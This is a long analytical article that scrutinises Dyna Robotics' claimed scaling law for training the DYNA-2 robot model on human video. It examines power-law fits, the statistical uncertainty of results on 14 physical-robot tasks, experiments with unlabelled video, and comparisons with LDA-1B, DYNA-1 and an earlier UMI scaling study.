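The R² was 0.86 for tasks the model had seen and 0.94 for tasks it had not. *EgoScale*, which covers more than 20,000 hours, also uses a formula of this type. The formula fits Dyna's robot errors almost exactly as well as the power law does, with an R² of 0.883 compared with 0.884.

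A model cannot predict a robot's movements perfectly, however much human video it is trained on. An operator may reach for a cup with either arm, for example, and nothing in the earlier frames shows which one. Human video may also be unable to teach a model certain things about grippers. Dyna's power law leaves out the floor, the error that more data cannot remove, so it wrongly implies that enough human video would bring the error to zero.

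The next table compares three formulas for the robot error. The first is Dyna's power law. The second subtracts 0.0239 from the error at each tenfold increase. The third is a power law with an assumed floor of 0.080, so that error = 0.080 + 0.337 × D^(−0.163).

| Hours | Measured | Power law | Fixed subtraction | Power law with a floor |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 0.180 | 0.187 | 0.185 | 0.189 |
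| 10,000 | 0.174 | 0.159 | 0.161 | 0.155 |
| 100,000 | 0.124 | 0.135 | 0.137 | 0.132 |
| 1,000,000 | 0.117 | 0.114 | 0.113 | 0.115 |
| 10,000,000 | | 0.097 | 0.089 | 0.104 |
| 1,000,000,000 | | 0.070 | 0.041 | 0.091 |

Up to a million hours, the three formulas never differ by more than 0.006, and all of them miss the 10,000-hour result by at least twice that, so the four measurements are not enough to choose between them. But at a billion hours, one formula gives an error more than twice as large as another. Halving the error from its level at a million hours would take about 200 million hours with fixed subtraction and 17 billion with the plain power law. With the floor, the error never falls that far.

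For Dyna's next target of ten million hours, the power law predicts a robot error of about 0.097, which is 17% below the result at a million. The other two formulas give 0.089 and 0.104, so the choice of formula matters moderately at this distance, but the scatter of the points matters much more. A standard 95% prediction interval runs from about 0.05 to about 0.18, and the upper end roughly matches the error of the 1,000-hour model. That end is surely too pessimistic, since nobody expects nine million more hours to undo all the progress so far. Still, a further fall of either 3% or 29% would be consistent with the law, and the difference would matter to anyone deciding whether to buy nine million more hours of video.

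### Why a low error does not guarantee a working robot

Mean squared error can be lower for a worse model when there are several good ways to do something. Suppose operators pass the vase from the earlier example on the left in half of the recordings and on the right in the other half, with the left path represented by −1 and the right path by +1. A good model picks a side at random. Half of the time it matches the operator and has no error, and half of the time it is off by 2, for a squared error of 4, so its mean squared error is 2. A bad model always predicts 0, which is straight through the middle, and hits the vase every time. It is always off by 1, so its mean squared error is 1, half that of the good model.

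Allshire and colleagues warn that developers can easily reduce the action error by giving the model fewer steps in which to turn noise into an action, but that this doesn't improve robot performance. With fewer steps, a model tends to produce an action closer to the average of the possible movements.

Accuracy@0.5 is more informative than MSE here because it is less likely to reward a model for predicting a safe average. In the vase example, the good model gets 50% and the bad one gets 0%, because the middle path is never within 0.5 of what an operator did. In Dyna's test, robot accuracy more than doubled over the ladder, from 6.7% to 15.9%, so the fall in robot error is probably not just the result of models predicting a safe average.

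The best direct evidence on whether offline scores predict success comes from the same ABC project. Allshire and colleagues tested 16 checkpoints of their own models on a pair of YAM arms, with 50 trials for each of three tasks: throwing bottles into a bin, loading plates into a rack and turning mugs the right way up. They found that success rates had a correlation of −0.84 with the loss on the training data, −0.89 with the action error on held-out recordings, and only −0.04 with the loss on held-out recordings.

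Two scores measure prediction error on held-out recordings. The loss measures how well the network predicts the direction from noise to action at a single step, while the action error compares the finished movement with the recorded one. In one model, the held-out loss fell at first and then rose, even as the robot kept improving, so a developer relying on the loss alone would have stopped training too early.

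This mostly supports Dyna's use of MSE, which also compares finished movements. But Allshire and colleagues trained their models on thousands of hours of robot data and varied the design, batch size and training time, while Dyna trained its models only on human video and varied the amount. The correlation may therefore not hold for Dyna's models. Even in their own tests, Allshire and colleagues found that offline scores could not reliably predict success rates or show how a robot would fail. They use the scores for small design decisions and test the important ones on robots.

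Average prediction error also doesn't show when the mistakes happen. Suppose a robot takes 30 seconds to pick up a key, carry it to a lock and insert it, and the insertion takes one second. If the error is initially the same throughout, halving it during the insertion lowers the average by less than 2%, but the robot may now succeed where it always failed. Predicting the arm's path across the table more accurately could lower the average by 15% without affecting whether the key goes in.

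Most importantly, Dyna ran these tests before post-training, and nobody deploys a model in that state. Developers first post-train it on demonstrations from the robot it will control. These may teach every model in the series the same things, which would shrink or erase the differences from pretraining. *HumanScale* is closer to practice because it measures prediction error after robot post-training. *Open-HumanWAM* (2026), an open project to train world-action models on human and robot data, goes further and measures how often the robot succeeds. Dyna's co-founder Jason Ma would probably accept that test. The video podcast Silicon Valley 101, introducing an October 2026 interview with him, called real deployment the "only evaluation" of a robot, and Ma said that customers don't know or care what kind of model is inside.

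## Fourteen tasks on physical robots

Dyna also tested its models on physical robots. Its engineers post-trained the pretrained model from each rung on robot demonstrations of 14 tasks, then used it to control robots attempting those tasks. gmagazine lists nine of them: turning a lockbox key, untwisting a bottle cap, fetching a particular drink from a fridge, clearing trash from trays, packing first-aid kits, constructing totes, scooping food, tying rope and preparing hangers.

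The robots came in three types. The first was a pair of six-joint YAM arms with parallel-jaw grippers, which open and close like tongs. The second had the same arms with WUJI-2 hands, which have 20 joints each, and the third was a prototype of Dyna's half-humanoid. Controlling hands is a much bigger problem than controlling grippers, because the posture of two arms takes 52 numbers to describe with these hands and only 14 with grippers.

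For each task, all four models learned from the same demonstrations, which never exceeded ten hours. Dyna also did not use human-robot alignment, in which developers explicitly teach a model which human movements correspond to which robot movements. Any gains from the human video therefore had to persist through ordinary robot training.

### Attempts, scores and evaluators

Dyna reports the result as a mean normalized score, which puts different tasks on one scale from 0% to 100%. Turning a key either succeeds or fails, but a graded score can give a robot 80% for packing four of the five items in a first-aid kit. A mean of 53% therefore doesn't imply that 53% of attempts succeeded.

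gmagazine's account leaves out the scoring rules, the number of attempts per task and whether the evaluators knew which model they were watching. The scores do contain a clue to the number of attempts. Those for the lockbox and the bottle cap are all multiples of 10%, as they would be after ten attempts. Drink retrieval has scores of 58%, 75% and 83%, which match 7, 9 and 10 successes out of 12. Twenty or 24 attempts would fit as well, and so would fewer attempts with partial credit, but ten and 12 are the smallest numbers that fit if each attempt simply passed or failed.

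Scoring rules can greatly change a result. According to topicqueue, the paper and published code for LeWorldModel, a model used for planning, set different goals and step limits for the same test. The same checkpoint scored 14% under one set of rules and 84% under the other. If Dyna used the same rules for every rung, its choice of rules affects how to interpret a score of 53%, but not whether the scores rose.

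Evaluators knowing which model is running is a bigger threat to the trend. An evaluator who expects the million-hour model to do well may unintentionally place the lockbox a little straighter or wait a few seconds longer before calling an attempt a failure. Blind testing is practical on real robots. The Toyota Research Institute's *A careful examination of large behavior models for multitask dexterous manipulation* compared robot policies pretrained on about 1,700 hours of demonstrations with policies trained on single tasks. The trials were blind and randomized, with 1,800 attempts on physical robots and more than 47,000 in simulation, and the researchers released the raw results. At ten or 12 attempts per task, Dyna's whole series would total between 560 and 672 attempts.

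### The scores

The first four columns of scores below come from gmagazine. The last column follows from them by arithmetic.

| Hours of human video | Mean of 14 tasks | Lockbox key | Bottle cap | Drink retrieval | Mean of the other 11 tasks |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 20% | 0% | 10% | 58% | 19% |
| 10,000 | 28% | 0% | 10% | 75% | 28% |
| 100,000 | 45% | 0% | 40% | 83% | 46% |
| 1,000,000 | 53% | 90% | 50% | 83% | 47% |

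The mean rose at every step and more than doubled from the first step to the last. This is probably Dyna's best evidence that human video helps robots, because it comes from tests on physical robots after the kind of post-training that a real deployment would need.

Most of the mean's 8-point rise between 100,000 and a million hours came from the lockbox task, whose score went from 0% to 90%. That added 90/14, or 6.4 points, to the mean. The 11 unlisted tasks averaged 47% at a million hours, against 46% at 100,000. The 47% comes from multiplying the overall mean of 53 by 14 to get 742 points, subtracting the 223 points of the three listed tasks, and dividing the remaining 519 by 11. Because the published figures are rounded, the actual gain on the unlisted tasks could be as large as 2.4 points, or there may be none. The calculation assumes that all 14 tasks count equally and that the listed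 scores are the ones used in the mean.

On most of the tasks, taken together, 900,000 more hours of video made hardly any measurable difference. This is hard to reconcile with the press release, which reported no plateau. It doesn't prove that there is one, since with about ten attempts per task, a real gain of ten points could easily have gone unnoticed. But most of the evidence that the last and by far the most expensive step helped comes from the lockbox task.

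Without the lockbox, the mean of the remaining 13 tasks rises with the amount of pretraining data, from 22% to 30%, 48% and 50% across the four models. Most of the improvement comes between 10,000 and 100,000 hours, where the offline error on robots also fell most sharply. Both tests used the same four pretrained models, so this agreement is weaker evidence than it may seem. If the 10,000-hour model came from an unlucky training run, it would have done badly in both.

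### The five tasks that a million hours did not win

The million-hour model was best on nine of the 14 tasks. gmagazine does not name the other five, but drink retrieval may be one of them, because the 100,000-hour model scored the same on it.

A good deal depends on how Dyna counted ties. If a tie for first place counted as best, then on all five tasks some model with less video did better. If only an outright win counted, a few of the five may be harmless ties, but then the million-hour model must have won outright on seven of the 11 unlisted tasks. With ten pass-or-fail attempts, the smallest possible win is ten points, so seven wins are worth at least 70. All 11 tasks together gained only about 12. The remaining four must therefore have lost nearly 60 points between them, or about 15 each. (Partial credit would allow smaller wins and smaller losses.)

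A loss of 15 points is one or two attempts out of ten, so chance could explain it. Some tasks may also depend on things a robot cannot learn from human video, such as how a particular gripper slips on a particular plastic.

The model trained on a million hours of video did best on nine of the 14 tasks, which is unlikely to be chance alone. If the amount of video made no difference, each of the four models would be best on about a quarter of the tasks, and the million-hour model would win nine or more only about 0.2% of the time. But if 100,000 hours and a million hours were equally good, and both always beat the smaller datasets, the million-hour model would still win nine or more about 21% of the time. The count is therefore quite convincing evidence that much more video beats very little, but we can learn almost nothing from it about whether the last 900,000 hours helped.

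### How far luck can move a score

If a robot's true success rate is p, the probability of exactly k successes in n independent attempts is

C(n, k) × p^k × (1 − p)^(n − k)

where C(n, k) is the number of ways to choose which k attempts succeed. This is the binomial distribution, and it gives a range of true rates that are compatible with a score.

Take the lockbox at 100,000 hours, and assume ten attempts, all failures. The probability of ten failures is (1 − p)^10. A 95% interval leaves out the rates that would make so low a score less than 2.5% likely, so its upper end is where

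(1 − p)^10 = 0.025

which gives p = 0.31. A robot that fails ten times in a row could still be one that would succeed almost a third of the time in the long run.

At a million hours, the score was nine out of ten. The lower end of the interval is the rate at which nine or more successes would be only 2.5% likely:

10 × p^9 × (1 − p) + p^10 = 0.025

The solution is p = 0.555. The same method gives the other intervals in this table.

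| Task and hours of video | Assumed successes | Score | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lockbox key, 100,000 | 0 of 10 | 0% | 0–31% |
| Lockbox key, 1,000,000 | 9 of 10 | 90% | 55–100% |
| Bottle cap, 1,000 | 1 of 10 | 10% | 0–45% |
| Bottle cap, 1,000,000 | 5 of 10 | 50% | 19–81% |
| Drink retrieval, 1,000 | 7 of 12 | 58% | 28–85% |
| Drink retrieval, 1,000,000 | 10 of 12 | 83% | 52–98% |

The two lockbox intervals are far apart. If both models were equally good, a gap as wide as zero against nine would turn up about once in 8,000 comparisons, according to Fisher's exact test, a standard method for small samples. Luck in the attempts can't explain that gap, even allowing for the lockbox being the most dramatic of 14 tasks. The bottle cap and drink retrieval results show little on their own, because gaps at least as wide as those between 1,000 and a million hours would turn up by luck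 about 14% of the time for the bottle cap and 37% for drink retrieval.

The mean is steadier because it pools all the tasks. With ten attempts per task, each rung's mean comes from 140 attempts, and the difference between two rungs has a margin of error of at most ±12 points. The total rise of 33 points is far outside that margin, and the 17-point rise in the middle is also outside it, but the 8-point rises at either end are within it. To have an 80% chance of detecting a true improvement from 45% to 53%, Dyna would need about 600 attempts per rung, or 43 per task. The 50 trials per task that Allshire and colleagues ran on their own robots would have been enough.

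These intervals account for chance variation between attempts but not between training runs. If Dyna post-trained the 100,000-hour model on the lockbox again, the new policy might sometimes turn the key, or it might fail every time as before.

### Steady averages and sudden jumps

The mean score rises almost linearly with the logarithm of hours of video, gaining about 11.6 points for each tenfold increase (R² = 0.98). Scores for lockbox key turning do not follow this trend at all.

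Both can be true because averaging smooths out jumps that happen at different amounts of training data. Suppose each of ten tasks always fails below a certain amount of data and always succeeds above it. If two tasks cross their thresholds with each tenfold increase in data, the average success rate rises by 20 points each time, although no task improves gradually. A company could forecast that average quite well and still not know which task would start working next. A customer who wants one particular job done needs a forecast for that job, and three successive scores of 0% gave no indication that the next would be 90%.

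A task's score can jump suddenly because the robot has to get several steps right in a row. Say the lockbox takes five steps: grasp the key, carry it over, line it up, push it in and turn it. If each step succeeds 50% of the time, the robot completes 0.5^5, or 3%, of its attempts. At 80% per step it completes 33%, and at 98% it completes 90%. The steps may have been improving while the final score stayed near zero. Alternatively, one step may have been impossible until the model became precise enough to hit the keyhole.

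Dyna could distinguish these explanations by recording how far each attempt got. If the key reached the keyhole more often at 100,000 hours than at 1,000, the robot was making progress that pass-or-fail scoring doesn't measure, and an engineer could have predicted the success. The offline tests gave little sign of it, since the error on robots fell by only 6% between the last two rungs.

### The ceiling at 100%

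A score can't keep growing by the same percentage forever, because it would eventually pass 100%, whereas a prediction error can keep shrinking by the same percentage without reaching zero. The next table extrapolates from Dyna's four means using three fitted formulas. The first is a power law for the score, which multiplies the score by 1.40 for each tenfold increase in video. The second is the straight line described above. The third is a power law for the shortfall, the distance between the score and 100%, which multiplies the shortfall by 0.83 for each tenfold increase.

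| Hours | Measured | Power law for the score | Straight line | Power law for the shortfall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 20% | 20% | 19% | 18% |
| 10,000 | 28% | 29% | 31% | 32% |
| 100,000 | 45% | 40% | 42% | 43% |
| 1,000,000 | 53% | 57% | 54% | 53% |
| 10,000,000 | | 80% | 66% | 61% |
| 100,000,000 | | 112% | 77% | 68% |

The power law for the score passes 100%, the highest possible score, before 100 million hours of video, and the straight line passes it at about ten billion. The power law for the shortfall never reaches 100%, so it is the only one of the three that could hold indefinitely. It is also the most discouraging, since it predicts that a mean score of 90% would take about 200 trillion hours.

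These figures are not reliable forecasts, because they come from four data points and in practice a company would add robot data long before it collected trillions of hours of data. They do show that a power law for prediction error can't simply be applied to success on a robot. gmagazine gives fitted formulas only for the offline tests, so the physical results are better described as a trend than as a scaling law.

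### Three figures in the press release

The rise from 20% to 80–90% in the press release comes from a single manufacturing task, as topicqueue pointed out, so it doesn't conflict with a 14-task mean that ends at 53%. The newsletter doesn't name the task, but it can't be one of the three in the table of scores, because the lockbox started at 0%, the bottle cap ended at 50% and drink retrieval started at 58%. The plural in Dyna Robotics' phrase "high-precision manufacturing tasks" makes one result sound like several.

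The press release lists 15 tasks and the technical report 14; Dyna may have dropped a task or merged two. The word "aggregated" in the press release matters more than the number, because it means that the combined score improved, not necessarily that every task did. A week after the launch, CFi.CN's *DYNA-2人形机器人模型发布成功率90% 产业链爆发在即* (2026), an item on a Chinese financial news site, missed this distinction. It reported that performance on all 15 tasks rose with the amount of data and put a 90% success rate in its headline.

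Dyna may have recorded 13 minutes of robot data for the bottle cap task and used ten after trimming, but either amount is remarkably small. More seriously, the press release says the robot hands can twist open a cap after this brief training but doesn't mention that they succeeded in about half of their attempts.

Dyna issued a correction to the press release, which it described as a minor text change. The corrected version still has all three figures.

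### What the robot demonstrations contribute

Dyna tested policies on these 14 tasks only after post-training them on robot data, so there are no scores for policies without it. Each task used ten hours of robot data or less, for a total of at most 140 hours, compared with a million hours of video. One operator could record 140 hours in about 18 eight-hour days.

The robot demonstrations were the same for every amount of human video, so they cannot explain why the mean rose from 20% to 53%. "Powered entirely by human data" is therefore a fair description of that improvement, but it is misleading about the robots themselves, because the demonstrations may well explain most of the initial 20%. A useful comparison would be a model trained on the robot demonstrations directly from the original video generator, with no human video. A score of 18% would mean that the first 1,000 hours of human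 video contributed almost nothing, while a score of 2% would mean that they contributed nearly all of the initial 20%.

Dyna held the robot data fixed, so the results also don't show how much more of it would help. Suppose the 100,000-hour model would reach 53% with 20 hours of demonstrations per task instead of ten. Then 140 extra hours of teleoperation across the fourteen tasks would have given the same improvement as 900,000 extra hours of video. The video could still be the better purchase, because a company pays for it once and can use it for every later task, while demonstrations help mainly with the task they show. To measure how much video an hour of demonstrations can replace, Dyna would have to vary both, for example by post-training each of the four models on one, three and ten hours of demonstrations per task.

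The bottle cap task comes closest to showing what human video can do when robot data is scarce. The robot's two arms and hands have 52 joints in total, and ten minutes of robot data is about 30 demonstrations if each takes 20 seconds. With the same demonstrations, success rose from 10% to 50% as the amount of human video increased. The increase could be due to chance. If the effect is real, it is surprising, because labels based on wrist poses and grasp signals record very little of how fingers unscrew a cap, so the model would have had to learn much of that through video prediction.

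Robot hands are also where cheap human video would be most valuable. In the Silicon Valley 101 interview that TMTPost published, Dyna co-founder Jason Ma said that teleoperating robot hands is much harder than teleoperating grippers, and is also difficult to speed up. For now, Dyna treats its work on hands as pure basic research and has no plans to deploy them, because Ma considers the hardware too immature.

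## Adding video without action labels

Each step up the data ladder added both footage and labelled hand movements, so the ladder cannot show which of the two made DYNA-2 better at predicting robots. To separate them, Dyna's researchers ran a side experiment in which they kept the labelled human video at 50,000 hours and added up to 50,000 hours of human video without action labels. The model could learn only to predict what the camera would record next from the added video. The researchers then measured its error on robots that were absent from training, and on people.

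| Unlabelled hours added | Error on robots | Robot error, compared with no added video | Human-video error, compared with no added video |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.340 | 100% | 100% |
| 1,000 | 0.245 | 72% | 101% |
| 10,000 | 0.170 | 50% | 103% |
| 50,000 | 0.120 | 34% | 104% |

The error on robots fell by almost two thirds, from 0.340 to 0.120, while the error on people rose slightly. (The second figure is 35% of the first, so the 34% probably comes from less rounded figures.) On the main ladder, a thousandfold increase in video reduced the robot error by only 35%.

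Dyna repeated the experiment with 250,000 hours of labelled video and up to 750,000 hours without labels. The robot error fell from 0.10 to 0.084, or about 16%. Because the 0.10 is rounded, the true fall could be from 11% to 20%. Unlabelled video still helped at this scale, but much less than in the earlier experiment.

If most of the video needs no labels, developers can use footage where the hands are blurred or out of frame, and perhaps ordinary web video, which the company Rhoda AI has studied. But Dyna used at least 50,000 labelled hours in all of these experiments, more than *DreamDojo*'s entire collection, so the results don't show that a model can learn to act from unlabelled video alone.

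### The first thousand hours

In the table, robot error fell by 28% when 1,000 hours of footage were added. That drop looks too large, since the model had only 2% more footage.

The most likely explanation is that the 50,000 labelled hours trained only action prediction in this experiment. The first 1,000 unlabelled hours would then have introduced training in frame prediction, a much bigger change than adding 2% more video. This would also explain why the model with no added video had an error of 0.340, nearly twice that of the smallest model on the main ladder. The smallest model had at most a fiftieth as much labelled video, but it also learned to predict frames.

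After that first step, the error kept falling, from 0.245 at 1,000 unlabelled hours to 0.120 at 50,000. A power law through those two points has an exponent of about 0.18, so ten times more unlabelled video would reduce the error by about 34%, compared with 15% for ten times more video on the main ladder.

Even this part of the curve may reflect more than the number of hours. If Dyna's training program drew clips in proportion to the size of each collection, frame prediction took up about 2% of training at 1,000 hours and half of it at 50,000. The model may have improved because it saw more varied footage or because it spent more time predicting frames. Dyna could separate these effects by keeping frame prediction at half of training and changing only the hours of unique footage, repeating the smaller collections as needed.

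### Checking the numbers against the main ladder

The results of these experiments should match the ladder's where the amounts of video are the same. The last column below comes from the ladder's power law for robots, 0.306 × D^(−0.0713), where D is the total hours of labelled and unlabelled video.

| Labelled hours | Unlabelled hours | Error on robots | Error the ladder's law gives for the same total |
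|---|---|---|---|
| 50,000 | 0 | 0.340 | 0.141 |
| 50,000 | 1,000 | 0.245 | 0.141 |
| 50,000 | 10,000 | 0.170 | 0.140 |
| 50,000 | 50,000 | 0.120 | 0.135 |
| 250,000 | 0 | 0.10 | 0.126 |
| 250,000 | 750,000 | 0.084 | 0.114 |

They agree well in one place, where a model trained on 50,000 hours of each kind had an error of 0.120 and the ladder's 100,000-hour model had 0.124.

The results with 250,000 labelled hours are harder to reconcile with the ladder. Before Dyna added any unlabelled video, the model trained on those hours already had a lower error than the ladder's million-hour model (0.10 against 0.117). With the unlabelled video it had a million hours in total, the same as the top rung, and its error was 28% lower. If nothing else had changed, Dyna could improve its best model by discarding labels. That could be true, because labels contain tracking errors and the 250,000 hours may have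 had the most accurate ones. But a larger model, a longer training run or a different choice of robot recordings would explain the gap just as well, and the press release gives none of these details.

The two starting points are also inconsistent. Going from 50,000 to 250,000 labelled hours, with no unlabelled video, cut the error from 0.340 to 0.10. That would need an exponent of about 0.76, more than ten times the ladder's. The 250,000 labelled hours were probably also used to train frame prediction, while the 50,000 were not. If so, the drop from 0.340 to 0.120 comes mostly from introducing frame prediction, and the drop from 0.10 to 0.084 comes from adding video to a model that already predicts frames. The smaller drop is more useful for deciding how much video to buy.

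### Training on actions alone

Dyna also trained some models to predict both future frames and actions, and others to predict only actions. The models trained to predict both had lower error on all 39 robot tasks, at every amount of labelled video Dyna tried.

The repetition across different amounts of video is more convincing than the score of 39 out of 39, because one bad training run could make a model lose on every task. Each amount of video required new training runs, so the action-only model would have had to get a bad run each time for bad luck to explain the results.

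Dyna found that the action-only models overfitted badly as the labelled data grew, and that only joint training kept producing improvements. This seems odd, because larger datasets are harder to memorise and so more data normally reduces overfitting. Perhaps the action-only models were specialising in human bodies rather than memorising clips, which would make them worse at predicting robots the longer they trained on human data.

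The result shows that the scaling law depends on how Dyna trained the model. More human video made DYNA-2 better at predicting robots, but a company that bought the same million hours and trained only on the hand movements might gain very little.

Dyna Robotics also reports that training with video prediction raised scores by 133% on instruction-following tasks, in which a robot has to make different movements depending on what a user asks for. Such an effect is plausible because written instructions reach DYNA-2's action transformer only through its video transformer. But the press release doesn't give the starting score, so readers can't tell whether the robot became good enough to be useful to a customer. A rise from 3% to 7% is an improvement of 133%, as is a rise from 30% to 70%.

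### Why predicting frames might help with robots but not people

When a person reaches for a drawer, a model can predict the wrist's next movement largely from the opening fingers, the speed of the arm and the headset's turn towards the handle. These cues also work in held-out human video, but they are missing from a robot recording, where a gripper approaches at a different speed and the camera stays still.

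To predict the next frames, the model also has to learn that the drawer slides outwards, that its contents move with it and that the handle stays attached to the front. All of this remains true when a robot pulls the handle, so learning it should help the model infer which movement would produce a given change in the scene, even with an unfamiliar arm.

The error on human video has much less room to fall, because the clues from the body already work well and tracking errors limit how low the measured error can go. Frame prediction may even take some of the network's capacity away from actions, which would explain the 4% rise. A change this small could also be chance, although the error rose at each step.

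Frame prediction may also preserve knowledge the model started with. DYNA-2 starts from a video generator, which has already learned a lot about how things look and move. Training it only on wrist and grasp labels could overwrite much of this. A small amount of video might be enough to prevent that, which would fit the large effect of the first 1,000 hours.

Video Prediction Policy 2, the world-action model from Chen, is trained in an order that fits this explanation. It first continues video training on varied manipulation clips and adds the action module only at the end. In zero-shot tests on real ALOHA robots, its success rate was 18.5 percentage points higher than the strongest competitor's. The competitors differed in other ways too, so the training order may explain only part of the gap.

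Dyna could test the two explanations by adding video that shows no handling of objects, such as street traffic. If traffic video reduced the robot error as much as cooking video does, the benefit would come mainly from protecting the original video model. If it did not, the model must be learning something from the footage of hands at work.

Other research provides some evidence that this kind of knowledge transfers to robots. In *Robot Self-Improvement via Human-Video Dynamics Models*, Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2026) trained a model on human video to predict how a scene will change after a given wrist movement. When a robot failed at a task, this model and two others proposed and ranked corrections, which then served as training examples. Success rose from 40% to 81% across seven tasks on a mobile robot and a stationary arm. The robots' own attempts also helped adapt the models, so the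 gain did not come from human video alone.

Ye and colleagues found that video-only demonstrations by people or other robots improved the performance of NVIDIA's DreamZero on unseen tasks by more than 42%. DreamZero had already learned how to move a robot's arms from robot data, so it only had to learn what to do from the new video.

### Similar results from LDA-1B

*LDA-1B* (Lyu, Liu et al., 2026) tested a similar idea with a different model and different data. Researchers from Peking University, the robot maker Galbot and several other organisations assembled about 8,000 hours of recordings from real robots and 8,600 from simulated robots. They added recordings of people, 7,200 hours with action labels and 10,000 without.

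Each kind of recording trained only the skills it was suited to teach. Good demonstrations trained all of them, including choosing actions. Recordings with clumsy or inaccurate movements trained the model to predict how a scene changes and to identify which movement caused a change, but not to choose actions. Video without action labels trained the model only to predict future scenes.

To measure the effect, Lyu and colleagues trained versions on growing amounts of data and tested them on held-out recordings from AgiBot World, a public robot dataset. A version that learned only to choose actions improved at first, then got worse when they added lower-quality recordings. The version with all the objectives improved with every addition, including the 10,000 hours of unlabelled human video they added after running out of labelled data.

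This result supports Dyna's finding that unlabelled human video can make a model better at predicting a robot's actions, but not the claim that it can do so without robot data, because LDA-1B was pretrained on thousands of hours of robot recordings. The action-only models may also have failed for different reasons. LDA-1B's action-only model imitated bad demonstrations, while Dyna's seems to have adapted too closely to people.

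The benefit was modest on simulated robots. Lyu and colleagues compared LDA-1B with a version of NVIDIA's GR00T that had the same number of trainable parameters but was pretrained only on high-quality data. LDA-1B succeeded in 55.4% of attempts at 24 kitchen tasks, and GR00T in 51.3%. Each model made 1,224 attempts, so the 4.1-point difference is barely larger than its margin of error of about 4 points.

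What a model predicts also seems to matter a great deal. LDA-1B predicts the output of DINO, an image network that describes objects and their positions while ignoring much of the lighting and texture. An earlier model, UWM, also learns frames and actions together but predicts compressed images instead, and Lyu and colleagues found that its performance levelled off and then fell as they added data. In the kitchen tasks, changing from compressed images to DINO's descriptions raised the success rate from 20.0% to 55.4%.

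DYNA-2 also predicts compressed images, but its error kept falling up to a million hours of video. Its pretrained video generator may explain the difference, since it could already produce visual details such as shadows and wallpaper and didn't have to learn them during further training. Whatever the reason, adding frame prediction to a robot model does not guarantee that more data will help.

Lyu and colleagues also checked whether the objectives interfere with each other. They compared gradients, the directions in which each objective would change the network's parameters. The gradients for predicting actions and for predicting scenes pointed in slightly opposite directions after 10,000 training steps, but in similar directions after 400,000. A short training run might therefore miss the benefit of joint training, which is another reason to find out how long Dyna's runs were before comparing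 their errors.

### DYNA-2 against DYNA-1

Dyna also tested whether the new type of model works better on physical robots than the old one. DYNA-1 starts from Qwen3-VL-4B, a model of images and text with about four billion parameters. Dyna trained DYNA-1 and an early version of DYNA-2 on the same pretraining data and robot demonstrations, with the same training settings, then tested three checkpoints of each on seven tasks.

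Across all tasks and checkpoints, DYNA-2's success rate was 1.55 times DYNA-1's, but its average grade was only 1.12 times as high. This could happen if many of DYNA-1's attempts fell just short of the pass mark, since a small improvement in quality would then turn many of them into successes.

In direct comparisons on the same task and at the same point in training, DYNA-2 won 65%, lost 29% and tied 6%. The smallest counts that give these percentages are 11 wins, five losses and one tie. If there were so few comparisons, two equally good models would produce a split at least that uneven about one time in five. Dyna regards the overall result as a lower bound because it had tuned its training process for DYNA-1. This is reasonable, but only a new comparison with settings tuned for each model could confirm it.

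In its press release, Dyna Robotics instead calls the 1.55 a ratio of "customer-quality pass" rates and adds that both models completed 99.9% of tasks. The ratio must therefore refer to a stricter standard than completion, since equal completion rates would give a ratio of 1. A robot may finish folding a towel, for example, but fail on quality because the corners don't meet. DYNA-1 can have met this standard at most about 65% of the time, since 1.55 times any higher rate would be more than 100%.

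DYNA-1 and DYNA-2 both passed Dyna's production criteria almost every time in house. At customer sites that neither model had seen in training, DYNA-2 passed 87% of the time and DYNA-1 46%, with equal amounts of post-training. The in-house tests had evidently become too easy to show any difference between the models.

Site operators who had not helped develop the models graded the work. That is better than having Dyna's engineers do it, although topicqueue notes that Dyna chose the evaluators. The 41-point gap is too large to be luck in individual attempts, unless there were only a handful of them. The number of sites matters more than the number of attempts, because if DYNA-1 struggled with the lighting or the tables at a single laundromat, even a thousand attempts there would have repeated the same problem. The press release mentions "a zero-shot customer deployment", which sounds like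 a single site.

Results at a customer's site also depend on more than the model. Dyna co-founder Jason Ma said in the Silicon Valley 101 podcast interview that TMTPost published that deployments need good monitoring, so that engineers know what a robot did that day and whether programs were competing for its onboard computer. A fair comparison would therefore run both models on the same robots with the same supporting software, ideally on the same days.

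Dyna also says DYNA-2 recovered by itself from disturbances while chopping food or clearing a workspace, whereas DYNA-1 failed and needed a person to step in. Recovering without help may matter more than slightly better folding to a business that wants to leave a robot alone for hours.

### Why a better architecture says little about hours

None of these comparisons measures the effect of more human video. Dyna trained both models on the same data so that the amount of data could not explain the difference.

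In the power law error = a × D^(−b), a better architecture can lower a without changing b. Suppose a new design reduces the robot error by 20% at every amount of video. With the ladder's exponent of 0.0713, a company would need about 23 times as much video to get the same reduction from the old design. The new design is worth having, but adding a million hours to the same starting amount of video still reduces the error by the same percentage as it would with the old design.

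DYNA-2 also differs from DYNA-1 in several ways at once. It started from a model already trained on other video, which Dyna's million hours do not include. Every rung of the ladder had this same earlier training, so it cannot explain why the larger rungs did better, but it may explain much of the lead over DYNA-1. The training objective and the connection between images and actions changed as well. Yu and colleagues describe this problem of simultaneous changes in comparisons of world-action models generally.

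Dyna could test whether the architecture affects how much each hour of video helps by training DYNA-1 on the same four amounts of human video. If DYNA-1's error fell as steeply as DYNA-2's, the new architecture would only give robots a better starting point. If DYNA-1 stopped improving at 10,000 hours, whether a million hours were worth buying would depend on the architecture.

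## An earlier law: more environments and objects, not more hours

Dyna measures its training data in hours. An earlier scaling study, *Data Scaling Laws in Imitation Learning for Robotic Manipulation* (Lin, Hu and colleagues, 2025), instead counted the places and objects in its training data. Researchers from Tsinghua University and two institutes in Shanghai posted it in October 2024, almost two years before DYNA-2. They found that a robot's performance depended far more on the number of different places and objects than on the number of demonstrations. They collected more than 40,000 demonstrations and ran more than 15,000 rollouts on a physical robot.

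People recorded the demonstrations without a robot, using UMI, a hand-held gripper with a camera on it that they used like tongs. Software worked out the gripper's path from the video, and about 90% of the recordings were usable. For the tests, the researchers mounted a gripper and a camera on a robot arm, so the robot's view and movements closely resembled those in the training data. DYNA-2 has to transfer what it learns from bare hands to grippers, which is much harder. But these earlier demonstrations also came entirely from people, so Dyna's claim to the first scaling law "powered entirely by human data" needs to be narrowed to video of ordinary human activity.

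### Varying one thing at a time

Each policy learned a single task. One task was to grasp a capped bottle, tip it as if pouring into a mug, and stand the bottle on a red coaster. The other was to pick up a computer mouse and place it on a mouse pad, facing forwards.

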